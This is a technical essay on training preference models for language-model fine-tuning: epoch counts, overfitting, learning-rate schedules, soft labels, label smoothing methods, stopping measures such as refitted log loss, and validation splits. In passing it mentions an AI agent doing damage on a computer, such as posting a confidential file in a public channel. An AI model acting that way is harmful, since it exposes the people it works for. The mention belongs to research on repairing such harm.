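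If 73% of people prefer the first answer in a pair, the true margin between the answers is 1. When each update uses a label from a new person, the average push on the model's margin *m* is 0.73 − σ(*m*), which is positive below 1 and negative above it, so the margin stays near 1 however long training continues. If every update instead reuses one label favoring the first answer, the push is 1 − σ(*m*), which never reaches zero, so the margin keeps growing.

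By this argument, the updates in a first pass point in the right direction on average. The expected loss can still rise at some steps, so the last checkpoint of that pass need not be the best one. If the model has learned only part of what it can learn from the pairs, a second pass may also do more good than harm, even though its updates are biased.

The pairs also need to be fresh, and an epoch count doesn't show whether they are. Logs of user requests contain the same question many times, sometimes with small changes, so an unfiltered dataset repeats popular prompts within a single epoch. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and kept at most 200 from any one user.

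Some developers create near-duplicates on purpose. In *FLOORA*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues at Autodesk (2026) trained a preference model for floor plans on 90,000 pairs. Architects ranked four layouts at a time, so each layout could appear in three pairs, and the team then added rotated copies. Rotation is a sensible way to teach a model that orientation doesn't matter, but each copy keeps the original's label, so any labeling error is repeated. The preference model also started from a language model already trained on the architects' corrected versions of top-ranked layouts, which closely resembled many of the winning answers in the preference data.

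### Second passes that failed and a fifth that didn't

Cohere's *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model for businesses, gives the strongest later warning against repeating data. Its developers found that their preference models memorised heavily and that performance collapsed on a second epoch over the same data, so they found more data instead. They trained the model for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality examples, then moved on to about 350,000 better ones with a much smaller learning rate. Cohere does not quantify the collapse or state the preference model's size.

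The NVIDIA run seems to have overfit within the first epoch. The team saved a checkpoint every ten steps, and validation loss was lowest at step 80 of 94. But they had kept only 5% of 3,274 items for validation, about 160 items or 330 pairs, so the ranking of neighbouring checkpoints is partly due to chance. Wang and colleagues stopped at one epoch because earlier work had reported overfitting beyond it. Their result is consistent with the one-epoch rule, but they did not train longer to test it.

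Zhu and colleagues tested preference models of three sizes on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness (HH) comparisons and found that ordinary training began to overfit after one to two epochs.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) got a different result in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained preference models for five epochs to study how the margins of individual pairs evolve, and held-out accuracy had not fallen significantly by the end. They used three datasets: human judgments of answers to general questions, preferences inferred from votes on technical answers, and pairs of answers that a language model wrote, one meant to be better and one worse.

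| Source | Model size | Training data | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | 6 billion | 33,000 ranked prompts | Validation loss | Clearly worse with several epochs |
| Cohere | Not given | About 4 million examples, then 350,000 | "Performance" | Collapse on a second epoch |
| Wang and colleagues | 70 billion | About 3,100 items, two pairs each | Validation loss | Lowest at 85% of the only epoch |
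| Zhu and colleagues | 125 million, 1 billion, 3 billion | HH comparisons | Test loss | Overfitting after one to two epochs |
| Singhal and colleagues | 7 billion | 18,000 to 100,000 pairs | Held-out accuracy | No significant fall by epoch five |

A preference model can tolerate five epochs without benefiting from them. Singhal and colleagues trained the models they went on to use until held-out accuracy stopped rising, which usually took one or two epochs. Training took longer on some of the datasets they had altered, for instance to remove a bias towards long answers. A fixed limit of one epoch would have stopped those runs while held-out accuracy was still rising.

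### What might explain the disagreement

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Singhal and colleagues tracked accuracy, whereas Ouyang and colleagues reported that log loss got worse. Like the single-pair model, a preference model could keep its accuracy through five epochs but lose its calibration.

Something about the comparisons themselves, not only the measure, affects how many passes a model tolerates. Zhu and colleagues ran the same experiment on a second dataset, of summaries of Reddit posts. With the same model sizes and settings, ordinary training lowered test accuracy noticeably on the HH data but hardly at all on the summaries.

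I expect the most important factor to be how closely the model has fitted its training labels, which the number of epochs measures only roughly.

Singhal and colleagues recorded the margin of every training pair from the second epoch to the fifth. Most margins stayed near zero, so the model had not memorised its data and had little overfitting. This may be because the team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additions. They appear to have used it for the preference models as well as the policies.

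Model size alone explains little of the difference in how many passes these models tolerate. Zhu and colleagues saw overfitting at both 125 million and 3 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter models that held up for five epochs were larger than either. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference any better. Cohere had far more data than anyone else in the table and reported the worst collapse.

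Label noise should affect how many epochs a preference model tolerates, because in theory most of the harm from extra epochs comes from fitting wrong labels. But none of these studies varied both noise and the number of epochs in the same experiment, so the effect remains a prediction.

The InstructGPT runs suggest that repeating the data causes the overfitting. Raising the learning rate by 50% for one epoch gave similar performance, while a second epoch did obvious damage. If overfitting depended only on how far training had moved the weights, the higher learning rate should have done roughly half as much damage as the second epoch. This evidence is only suggestive, because Adam complicates the link between learning rate and distance travelled, and "similar performance" could include a small loss.

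One epoch is a sensible default when updating all the weights of a large model on noisy human labels. A trial run of two epochs will show whether one epoch suits the dataset. If the training loss drops sharply at the start of the second epoch but the validation loss doesn't, the model had already memorised a good deal of the data in the first.

### Stopping in the middle of a learning-rate schedule

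A trial run of that kind has a complication. Developers usually lower the learning rate as training proceeds, along a curve whose length they fix in advance. InstructGPT's preference model used a cosine schedule that ended at 10% of the initial rate. After a fraction *f* of the run, the rate is

initial rate × (0.55 + 0.45 cos(π*f*))

Halfway through, it is still 55% of the initial rate. At 85% of the run, it is about 15%.

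Lowering the learning rate at the end of training lets the model average over many labels instead of reacting to the latest few. In the single-pair example with fresh labels, the margin never settles exactly at its true value of 1, because each new label moves it up or down. Its standard deviation around that value is roughly 0.7 with a step size of 1 and about 0.2 with a step size of 0.1, and the smaller step makes the loss due to this variation about ten times smaller.

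A checkpoint from the middle of a run has not been trained at the low learning rates that end the schedule, so it tends to look worse than a model whose schedule ends there. After the first epoch of a two-epoch run, the learning rate is still at 55% of its peak, whereas a one-epoch run would have lowered it to 10%. Reading both results off the two-epoch curve therefore tends to understate how well one epoch works. The second epoch may look helpful only because the learning rate fell during it. The small steps late in that epoch can also limit the damage from repeated data, flattening the curve and making the model seem more tolerant of repetition than it is.

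A clean comparison of two training lengths uses separate runs, each with a learning-rate schedule matched to its length. An alternative that takes less compute is to keep the learning rate constant, find the best checkpoint on the validation set, and then lower the rate over a short final stretch from that checkpoint. If the best checkpoint falls within the first epoch, the final stretch can use pairs the model had not yet reached, which avoids starting another pass.

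### Soft labels

Other methods try to make repetition less harmful by changing what the model learns from each pair. An ordinary label amounts to a claim that the recorded preference had a probability of 1. A soft label replaces this with a lower probability *s*, and the loss on the pair becomes

−*s* log σ(*m*) − (1 − *s*) log σ(−*m*)

The slope of the loss is σ(*m*) − *s*, which is zero when the model's probability equals *s*, so the loss now has its minimum at a finite margin. That margin is 2.2 for *s* = 0.9 and 0 for a tie (*s* = 0.5).

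Cohere used soft labels throughout. An ensemble of preference models relabelled the 4 million lower-quality examples. For the higher-quality examples, Cohere derived labels from how strongly people had preferred an answer or from ensembles, and moved examples to the lower-quality set if the ensemble disagreed with the human annotators. The most trusted pairs got a fixed label of 0.999, or 0.5 for ties. A label of 0.999 barely limits the margin, since it allows one of 6.9, which the single-pair model needed a training time of 1,000 to reach. Cohere doesn't say whether the second-epoch collapse happened with soft labels or ordinary ones.

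The crudest version, label smoothing, gives every pair the same slightly reduced label. It caps the model's confidence, but a mislabelled pair still pulls the model towards the wrong answer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) includes label smoothing as a baseline for two small language models, each trained on 40,000 and on 400,000 pairs. Compared with ordinary training, it changed accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source by between −0.6 and +0.2 percentage points. One would expect roughly this from a method that limits margins without correcting labels, though accuracy would not show a benefit to calibration.

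### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues proposed a method that does revise individual labels. In iterative data smoothing, each epoch has two steps. The model first trains on the current labels, which at the start are the ordinary ones. Then every label moves part of the way towards the model's own prediction:

new label = (1 − β) × old label + β × model's probability

The language-model experiments used a β of 0.7. If the model gives a recorded preference a probability of 0.6 after the first epoch, the label falls from 1 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. If the model has learned from other pairs that the recorded preference is probably a mistake and gives it a probability of 0.3, the label falls to 0.51, and the pair has almost no further influence on the ranking.

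The weight of the original human judgment in the label falls to 0.3 after one epoch, 0.09 after two and less than 0.03 after three, so by the fourth epoch the model is training almost entirely on its own earlier predictions. The method makes extra passes safer largely by replacing the human labels with these predictions.

In the differential equations that Zhu and colleagues use to analyse the method, the margin on a pair with a single label rises while the label falls, until the model's probability equals the label. The point where they meet depends on the ratio of their rate constants. If the margin's rate constant is ten times the label's, they meet at a margin of about 1.6 and a probability of 0.84. If it is a hundred times the label's, they meet at 3.4 and 0.97. The method keeps the margin from growing without limit, but the final value depends on a setting the developer chose rather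 than on how many people would agree with the label.

When pairs have conflicting labels, however, Zhu and colleagues prove that the method can settle only where every answer has the same score, so a model trained forever would lose everything it had learned. They defend the method because, when labels change slowly enough, the model comes close to the observed preference rates on frequently compared answers long before this happens, while scores for rarely compared answers stay near their starting values. They also designed a variant that can settle at the true scores. In preliminary experiments it did worse than the original and still overfit, which suggests that where these methods would eventually settle is a poor basis for judging them.

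The HH experiments used preference models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, trained at a learning rate of 10^(−5). With iterative data smoothing, the test loss kept falling until training converged, whereas ordinary training began to overfit after an epoch or two. The larger models gained more from smoothing after the first epoch, possibly because they predicted the labels more accurately.

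The result is less impressive than it sounds, for two reasons. First, the labels came from a preference model with 6 billion parameters rather than directly from people. The model scored the answers, and the team drew each label at random with the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives. The noise therefore matches the smaller models' assumptions exactly and includes none of the systematic disagreement between real labellers. Second, the team found it helpful to return to the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss at the end of each epoch, and they plotted the loss on a separate test set. Discarding worse checkpoints tends to produce a steadily falling curve, so some of the credit belongs to early stopping, which is part of the method.

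### Bayesian non-negative reward modelling

Duan and colleagues change the model instead of the labels. In place of the usual final layer, whose weights can be positive or negative, their version computes

score = θ · Φ

where θ is a list of non-negative numbers describing how strongly an answer shows each of a set of learned factors, and Φ is a list of non-negative weights shared by all answers. The model treats both as uncertain. For each answer, the language model outputs the parameters of a probability distribution over θ, and training works with random draws from it.

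The training objective rewards a high probability for the recorded preferences and subtracts η times a penalty, which measures how far the distributions of θ and Φ have moved from a starting assumption that favours small values. The penalty eventually grows in proportion to the size of θ, while the benefit from a larger margin shrinks exponentially. Beyond some point, increasing the margin adds more to the penalty than to the benefit, much as with a penalty on large weights. The random draws should also make it harder to memorise a pair through a finely balanced combination of features, because the ranking has to hold despite the noise.

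With 40,000 training pairs and Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the method raised accuracy from 68.8% to 74.2% on held-out pairs from the same source. With 400,000 pairs and the newer Gemma 2 of the same nominal size, it raised accuracy from 76.6% to 78.8%. Duan and colleagues also corrupted between 10% and 40% of the labels in the smaller dataset. At 40% noise, their model did about as well as an ordinary one trained with 10% to 20% noise.

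A model must resist wrong labels to train on them repeatedly without overfitting to them. But the Gemma models trained for two epochs, and a larger model with 8 billion parameters trained for one, so these results show better learning within the usual number of epochs rather than tolerance for more. The method also adds a setting, η. It beat ordinary training even at extreme values of η, but the best results may require some tuning, which again requires held-out pairs.

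## Which held-out measure to watch: accuracy, log loss or calibration

Held-out accuracy and log loss can favour different checkpoints from the same training run, because accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, while log loss also depends on its size. When a model becomes overconfident without reordering any pair, a developer who stops on log loss will stop earlier than one who stops on accuracy. The better measure depends partly on how the developer will use the scores.

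### Validation loss can rise while the ranking improves

Soudry and colleagues show that held-out accuracy and log loss are almost bound to diverge if training on separable data continues for long enough. Late in training the weights are close to ŵ log *t*, so a held-out pair with difference vector *x* has a margin of roughly (ŵ · *x*) log *t*. If ŵ · *x* is positive, the model ranks the pair correctly and its loss shrinks towards zero. If ŵ · *x* is negative, the margin falls without limit. The log loss of a large negative margin is almost equal to the margin's size, so it grows like log *t*. Other pairs cannot offset this growth because their losses cannot fall below zero, so a single validation pair on the wrong side of ŵ is enough to make the validation loss eventually rise logarithmically.

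In practice, one misranked pair would hardly matter. If ŵ · *x* is −0.5 for one pair in a thousand, the mean validation loss eventually rises by about 0.001 with each tenfold increase in training time. But preference models often misrank about a quarter of held-out pairs, and 250 such pairs in a thousand would raise the mean loss by 0.29 with each tenfold increase.

Soudry and colleagues' image classifier shows the same divergence. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

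| Epoch | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The epoch 50 checkpoint has the lowest validation loss of the six but the highest validation error. Training on to epoch 4,000 more than doubled the loss but removed 28% of the errors. By then the remaining mistakes had become extreme. Dividing the entire validation loss among the misclassified images gives an upper limit on their average loss. That limit was about 4 at epoch 50 and 13 at epoch 4,000. A loss of 13 corresponds to a probability of about two in a million for the correct class.

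Soudry and colleagues conclude that developers should use validation error, not validation loss, to decide when to stop training. The table supports this for CIFAR-10, though most of the drop in error came before epoch 400, when the network still misclassified a few training images. The theorem describes the later period, when the error fell by only another 0.2 points.

CIFAR-10's labels are also nearly all correct, unlike preference labels. In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) trained a similar classifier for 100 epochs on versions of CIFAR-10 that people had relabelled, one with about 17% of its labels wrong and another with about 40%. As the noise increased, both measures got worse with overtraining, the loss more drastically. With 40% noise, the test error was lowest at about epoch 5 and then rose until about epoch 50. So with noisy labels, a rising validation loss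 may reflect overconfidence, a worse ranking or both.

### Refitting the scale at each checkpoint

A simple diagnostic can separate these causes. At each checkpoint, the developer records the margin *m* of every validation pair and finds the one positive number *c* that minimises the average of

log(1 + e^(−c·m))

Multiplying every score by *c* does not change the ranking. If the validation loss has risen since an earlier checkpoint but the loss after refitting *c* has not, the model has only become overconfident. If both have risen, either the ranking is worse or the model has become worse at telling easy pairs from hard ones.

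This is a form of temperature scaling, a standard way of correcting a classifier's confidence after training. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) give the theory behind using it to decide when to stop. They split the expected log loss into calibration error, which the best possible remapping of the model's probabilities would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. Training seldom minimises both at the same time, so the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss is a compromise between them. But a developer can remove most of the calibration error after training, so they recommend stopping where the refitted loss is lowest and correcting the scale afterwards.

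In an invented example, a preference model is tested on 100 validation pairs. At an early checkpoint, it gives the 50 easy pairs margins of 2 in one direction or the other and ranks 44 of them correctly. It gives the 50 hard pairs margins of 0.5 and ranks 31 correctly. These success rates almost exactly match the model's probabilities. The other rows show three ways further training might change the model.

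| Checkpoint | Margin sizes (easy, hard) | Accuracy | Log loss | Best *c* | Refitted log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2, 0.5 | 75% | 0.516 | 0.99 | 0.516 |
| Overconfident | 6, 1.5 | 75% | 0.747 | 0.33 | 0.516 |
| Equally sure of everything | 3, 3 | 75% | 0.799 | 0.37 | 0.562 |
| Worse ranking | 6, 1.5 | 70% | 0.912 | 0.26 | 0.564 |

All three later checkpoints have a higher log loss than random guessing, which scores 0.693. Refitting shows that a change of scale can restore everything the overconfident checkpoint has lost. The checkpoint that is equally confident about every pair has the same accuracy as the early one, but it no longer distinguishes easy pairs from hard ones, and only the refitted loss shows that rescaling cannot fix this. The checkpoint in the last row misranks five more pairs, so its accuracy falls as well.

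The refit takes almost no computing because it reuses the recorded margins. The loss is convex in *c*, and Berta and colleagues find its minimum by bisection. Fitting *c* on the same pairs used to measure the loss makes the measured loss slightly too low, but with one fitted number the bias is only about 1/(2*n*) for *n* pairs, or 0.001 for 500 pairs.

Preference models suit this method well. Many classifiers also need a constant term to correct a bias towards one class, but a preference model doesn't, because swapping the two answers only reverses the sign of the margin. More flexible corrections, such as an arbitrary increasing function of the margin, can give better probabilities. But in general the corrected margins are no longer differences between scores, so a developer who needs one score per answer cannot use them.

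The evidence for stopping on the refitted loss comes from ordinary classifiers. Berta and colleagues trained two kinds of image network on three datasets, ten times each. Correcting the scale of the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss reduced the test loss considerably. Choosing the checkpoint by refitted loss reduced it further, and more consistently than choosing by accuracy. Stopping on refitted loss also helped in most cases on tables of numerical and categorical data with at least 10,000 rows, while stopping on accuracy often gave a poor log loss even after correction. The results were noisier and less clear on smaller tables, which had as few as 1,000 rows, with 16% held out for validation. Many preference datasets are no bigger than these.

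Ranjan and colleagues found that refitting made the loss and error curves agree again on their noisy image data. With 40% noise, the best temperature (1/*c*) kept rising during training, which indicates growing overconfidence. A developer can plot *c* over a training run to check for this.

### What the scores are for

Picking the best of several answers requires only their ranking, so accuracy and refitted log loss are both reasonable measures. Ordinary log loss, however, can lead the developer to stop training too early.

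In reinforcement learning the scale does matter. Singhal and colleagues use the standard objective, in which the policy earns the preference-model score minus λ times a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy that maximises this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its probability under the starting model) × e^(score/λ)

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of two answers, and λ is 1. A margin of 1 makes the optimal policy favour the better-scoring answer by 2.7 to 1. If overtraining doubles the margin, the odds become 7.4 to 1. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ.

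Singhal and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. On questions from WebGPT, a dataset of human judgments about long answers, their ordinary policy wrote 230 tokens on average. Tripling λ from 0.04 to 0.12 cut the average to 120. In a separate run, they kept λ at its usual value but normalised the scores by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation, and the average was 128. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the best policy, so the division probably explains most of the change. On their two other datasets, a simulated panel of judges preferred the ordinary policy's answers to those of the policy trained on normalised scores.

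If every margin is too large by the same factor, the developer can divide the scores by that factor or raise λ. No single value of λ can correct a model that is overconfident about some answers and not others, because training will push the policy most strongly towards the answers with inflated scores. The refitted loss reveals this uneven overconfidence if it occurs in the validation pairs, so it is the better stopping measure for reinforcement learning too, provided the developer then corrects the scale or tunes λ. If λ is fixed in advance and the scale is not corrected, ordinary log loss is safer because it penalises both uniform and uneven overconfidence.

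Some uses need actual probabilities, such as routing (deciding which model should handle a request) and safety gating (blocking answers that fail a check). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that these uses need an extra calibration layer. Refitting *c* on preference pairs is not enough, because it leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary. The extra layer needs labels on single answers, such as whether each one was correct.

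### Weaknesses of each measure

Accuracy is a coarse measure. On 500 validation pairs it can change only in steps of 0.2 percentage points, and a near-tie that moves from a margin of +0.01 to −0.01 counts as much as a pair that moves from +3 to −3. Labellers also disagree most on near-ties, so some of the movement in accuracy comes from pairs whose labels carry little information. And accuracy doesn't improve when a model becomes rightly more confident about easy pairs.

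Log loss uses more of the information in each margin than accuracy does, but a few pairs can dominate it. One pair with a margin of −10 adds 0.02 to the mean loss over 500 pairs, easily enough to change which checkpoint looks best. If that pair's label is wrong, log loss penalizes the model for ranking the pair correctly. Refitting *c* reduces the problem by shrinking all the margins, but a few extreme errors can then distort the fitted value.

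The Brier score is a compromise that squares, for each pair, the difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the recorded preference, so no pair can contribute more than 1. Like log loss, it is lowest on average when the model's probabilities are the true ones. Berta and colleagues suggest it for developers who don't want to refit the scale after every epoch, since it is less sensitive to sharp swings in confidence. In the invented example, tripling the margins raises the log loss by 45% but the Brier score by only about 15%, from 0.171 to 0.197. That is still well below 0.25, the score of a model that gives every pair 50%.

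The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. *RewardUQ* (2026) defines it for preference models by first sorting the predictions into bins by probability. The gap in each bin is the difference between the average predicted probability that people prefer the first answer and the share of pairs in which they did. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin. The order of the two answers must be random, because if the preferred answer always came first, the observed share would be 100% in every bin.

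Calibration error is a bad stopping measure on its own because a useless model can have zero calibration error. A model that gives every answer the same score predicts 50% for every pair. If the answers in each pair are randomly ordered, it is right about half the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Training could only raise its calibration error or leave it unchanged. Binned estimates of calibration error are also biased, as Berta and colleagues note, and vary with the choice of bins.

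### How well calibrated preference models are

Recent work suggests that better preference models also tend to be better calibrated. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) examined models from RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a preference model must pick the best of four answers. They converted the four scores into probabilities with a softmax, then compared the probabilities with how often the models were right. The models' ranking by calibration error correlated strongly, though imperfectly, with their ranking by benchmark score.

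The correlation was strongest for questions about safety and whether an answer stays on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that the model's confidence is a poorer guide to whether it is right in the last two categories because a small mistake can ruin an answer.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) found that accuracy and calibration improved together on the original RewardBench. Its models predict a probability for each of several quality grades instead of a single score. A baseline 32-billion-parameter language model had an accuracy of 69.6% and a calibration error of 26.7%. The new method improved these to 81.0% and 10.6%, and adding a further training technique improved them to 90.9% and 5.2%. The calibration figures group the grades into bad, normal and good, so they cannot be compared with figures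 for preference pairs.

These comparisons are between finished models, so they don't show that accuracy and calibration improve together during one model's training, and the CIFAR-10 results suggest that the two often don't. The score scale that works best on a benchmark may also differ from the one that suits human comparisons. If the benchmark's questions have clear right answers, a model that correctly predicts a 73% majority among people will look underconfident. Thies and colleagues leave open how miscalibration affects the language models trained on these scores.

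### What published projects stop on

Developers have used both log loss and accuracy. Zhu and colleagues and the HelpSteer3 team watched validation loss, while Singhal and colleagues watched held-out accuracy.

Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) describe their stopping rule in unusual detail in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*. Their preference model judges plans for repairing damage an AI agent has done on a computer, such as posting a confidential file in a public channel. They fine-tuned a language model with 0.6 billion parameters on 1,130 pairs, keeping 10% for evaluation. They trained for up to three epochs with a patience of three evaluations and kept the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss.

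The finished model only has to pick the best of ten plans, so the scale of its scores doesn't matter, yet the stopping rule penalised overconfidence. That matters more than usual here because the labels were so noisy. On pairs that two people judged, Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.15. If people chose the first and second plan equally often, they agreed about 57.5% of the time. Even a model that predicted every true preference probability exactly would then have a log loss of about 0.59 to 0.62, not far below the 0.693 from always predicting 50%. If the disagreement were spread evenly over all pairs, score margins only about twice their correct size would raise the loss back to 0.693. Evaluation loss could therefore reach its minimum well before the model's ranking is at its best.

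Accuracy would have been a poor alternative, because with 113 pairs, a changed prediction on one pair can shift it by nearly a percentage point. Refitted log loss would have suited the model's purpose better than either. People still preferred the agent with this preference model to the one without it, by an estimated 67% to 33%, but Li and colleagues did not compare stopping rules.

### Why the held-out margin is no substitute

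Some developers also track the average margin on held-out pairs. Unlike the training margin, it cannot grow just because the model has memorised labels, but it still grows with the scale of the scores. In the invented example, the mean margin is 0.82 at the early checkpoint and 2.13 at the checkpoint with the worse ranking, which is also worse on every other measure.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, provide direct evidence that the size of a model's margins can change with little change in their quality. They trained preference models on about 100,000 pairs, using either ordinary labels or one of three sets of soft labels. With the standard loss, the soft labels reduced the average size of the held-out margins by 10% to 18% but changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then refitted the scale of each model on about 11,000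 pairs and tested it on a similar number of others. The log losses were all between 0.513 and 0.515, so nearly all of the difference in margins was a difference in scale.

Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) take a more favourable view of wide margins in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*. They compared models of different sizes and found that the more accurate ones tended to have wider margins. They also changed the loss so that the preferred answer had to score higher than the rejected one by a target amount, which was larger when GPT-4 judged the quality difference to be greater. This raised accuracy on Anthropic's HH test set from 60.8% to 61.7%.

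Both findings are compatible with the margin being a poor stopping signal. Qin and colleagues trained every model for one epoch, so they compared different models after similar training, not successive checkpoints of one model. Their modified loss also widens margins by design. With a target of 1, the margin for a pair on which 73% of people agree settles at about 1.6 instead of 1, and the model gives the majority's choice a probability of 84%. The target amounts may well teach the model something useful about differences in quality, but a developer who uses them needs to refit the scale before comparing the model's log loss with an ordinary model's.

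## What the held-out comparisons should contain

Before choosing a stopping rule, a developer has to decide what should be new to the model in the validation set. If the held-out pairs share prompts, answers or labellers with the training pairs, whatever the model has memorised about these will also help it on the held-out pairs. Validation accuracy can then keep rising even when accuracy on pairs that share none of these is level or falling.

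### Pairs, prompts and users

The simplest split shuffles all the pairs and sets some aside. This works if every pair has its own prompt and answers, but it leaks a lot of information about the held-out pairs when the pairs come from rankings. Suppose labellers ranked nine answers to each prompt, and the developer holds out one of the resulting 36 pairs. Suppose also that a model has learned nothing about quality and has only memorised each answer's wins minus its losses in the training pairs. If the two held-out answers are *d* places apart in the ranking, the better one is ahead by 2(*d* − 1). The model therefore ranks the held-out pair correctly in 28 of the 36 possible cases and scores a tie in the other eight, where the answers are neighbours. Counting a tie as half right, its accuracy is 89%, compared with 50% on a new prompt.

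Keeping all pairs from one prompt on the same side of the split prevents this leak. Altered copies, such as the rotated floor plans in Autodesk's data, also need to stay with their originals.

A split by prompt can still leak through near-duplicates. One person may send the same instructions a hundred times with a different article pasted in, and a model that has seen 90 of the answers has an unfair advantage on the other ten. Splitting by user prevents this. Ouyang and colleagues say in their main text that they split InstructGPT's data by user ID, but in an appendix they say they split it by organisation ID because they wanted the validation set to contain different use cases from the training set. Splitting by organisation is stricter, since coworkers may share a template.

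Even with a clean split, held-out accuracy is an average, and Zhao warns that it can be high while the model fails systematically on a subgroup of prompts or for a minority of raters. For example, 1.9% of InstructGPT's customer prompts asked for information to be extracted from a text. If a preference model was right on 72% of all other pairs and guessed on the extraction pairs, its overall accuracy would drop by 0.4 points. A validation set of 1,000 prompts would contain about 19 extraction prompts, too few to show the problem. A developer who cares about a rare category needs to add extra pairs from it to the validation set and track accuracy on them separately.

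### New labellers

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues directly measured what a split by labeller adds. They trained five models, each with three random seeds, and found an accuracy of 72.4% (±0.4 points) on labellers seen in training and 69.6% (±0.9 points) on unseen ones. The gap of 2.8 points is nearly three times the combined uncertainty, so part of what the models learned was probably specific to the people who had labelled the training data.

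The gap would probably be larger if the held-out labellers differed more from the training labellers. All the labellers in the experiment had passed the same screening test, which selected partly for agreement with the researchers' rankings. They worked from the same instructions and asked questions in a shared chat room. Of the 19 who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35 and 44% were Filipino or Bangladeshi.

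If a developer changes the labelling instructions after collecting the training data, pairs held out from that data will still reflect the old instructions, however carefully the developer splits them. For example, OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

Holding out both users and labellers removes many pairs from training but yields few that are new in both respects. If each pair has one user and one labeller, and a developer reserves a tenth of the users and a tenth of the labellers, about 81% of the pairs remain for training and only about 1% have both a new user and a new labeller. The other 18% are still useful for validation, because half of them test new users with familiar labellers and the other half test the reverse. If accuracy falls on only one half,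 the developer knows whether the model has overfitted to the training users or to the training labellers.

### New answers

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey, distinguishes shifts in the answers, the questions and the subject area. Shifts in the answers seem to matter more than shifts in the questions. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a public preference model on English summaries, then machine-translated the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

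| Source text | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

In another test, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. Small changes to the summaries reduced accuracy faster than confidence, which made the model overconfident. With heavy changes, confidence fell too and calibration became excellent. So a preference model may be most overconfident on answers that are only slightly unfamiliar. When the source texts were completely random, accuracy fell less than the researchers expected, which suggests that the model judged the summaries partly without regard to the source texts. A developer can check for this by attaching the wrong prompts to the validation answers. If accuracy hardly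 changes, the model is mostly ignoring the prompt.

Paraphrasing is a milder test than translation. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports on preference models built from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. After training on UltraFeedback, a collection of general questions with AI-generated ratings, the preference models averaged 75.2% accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source. When GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the answers, accuracy fell to 66.5%. Some of that drop may have occurred because the rewriting evened out real differences in quality, so the old labels no longer applied. On mathematics and code, accuracy was 62.1%.

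In a more extreme case from the same experiment, models trained on a mathematics dataset reached 97.1% on held-out problems from it and 98.8% on another set of mathematics problems, but only 50.5%, about chance, on code and general questions. A developer monitoring only the mathematics sets would not have detected this failure.

Holding out the model that wrote the answers tests whether the preference model has learned the style of particular writers. The clearest numbers come from a related problem, predicting from the record of an AI agent's actions whether the agent succeeded. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trains a model to do this and measures its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure. For agents built on a language model absent from training, AUROC averaged 0.795 when the training records came from one language model and 0.835 when they came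 from two. It was about 0.86 with no language model held out. The tasks were the same throughout, so the gain came from the variety of language models. But on unseen benchmarks the predictor did no better than an untrained version, however many benchmarks it had trained on. A preference model that works with new writers may therefore still fail on new subjects, so a developer who expects both needs to test for both.

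### New datasets

Testing on another dataset changes many properties of the comparisons at once. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model separately on each of three helpfulness datasets and tested each version on all three.

| Trained on | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Accuracy on Anthropic Helpful | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
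| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 scores 18 points lower on Anthropic Helpful than on HelpSteer3, which overstates its failure to generalise. Even a model trained on Anthropic Helpful scores only 72.6% there, perhaps because the labels are noisier. It is fairer to compare the two models on Anthropic Helpful, where the gap is 12 points. The average gap across all 24 transfers in the study, which also covered harmlessness data and a second family of models, was 5.2 points.

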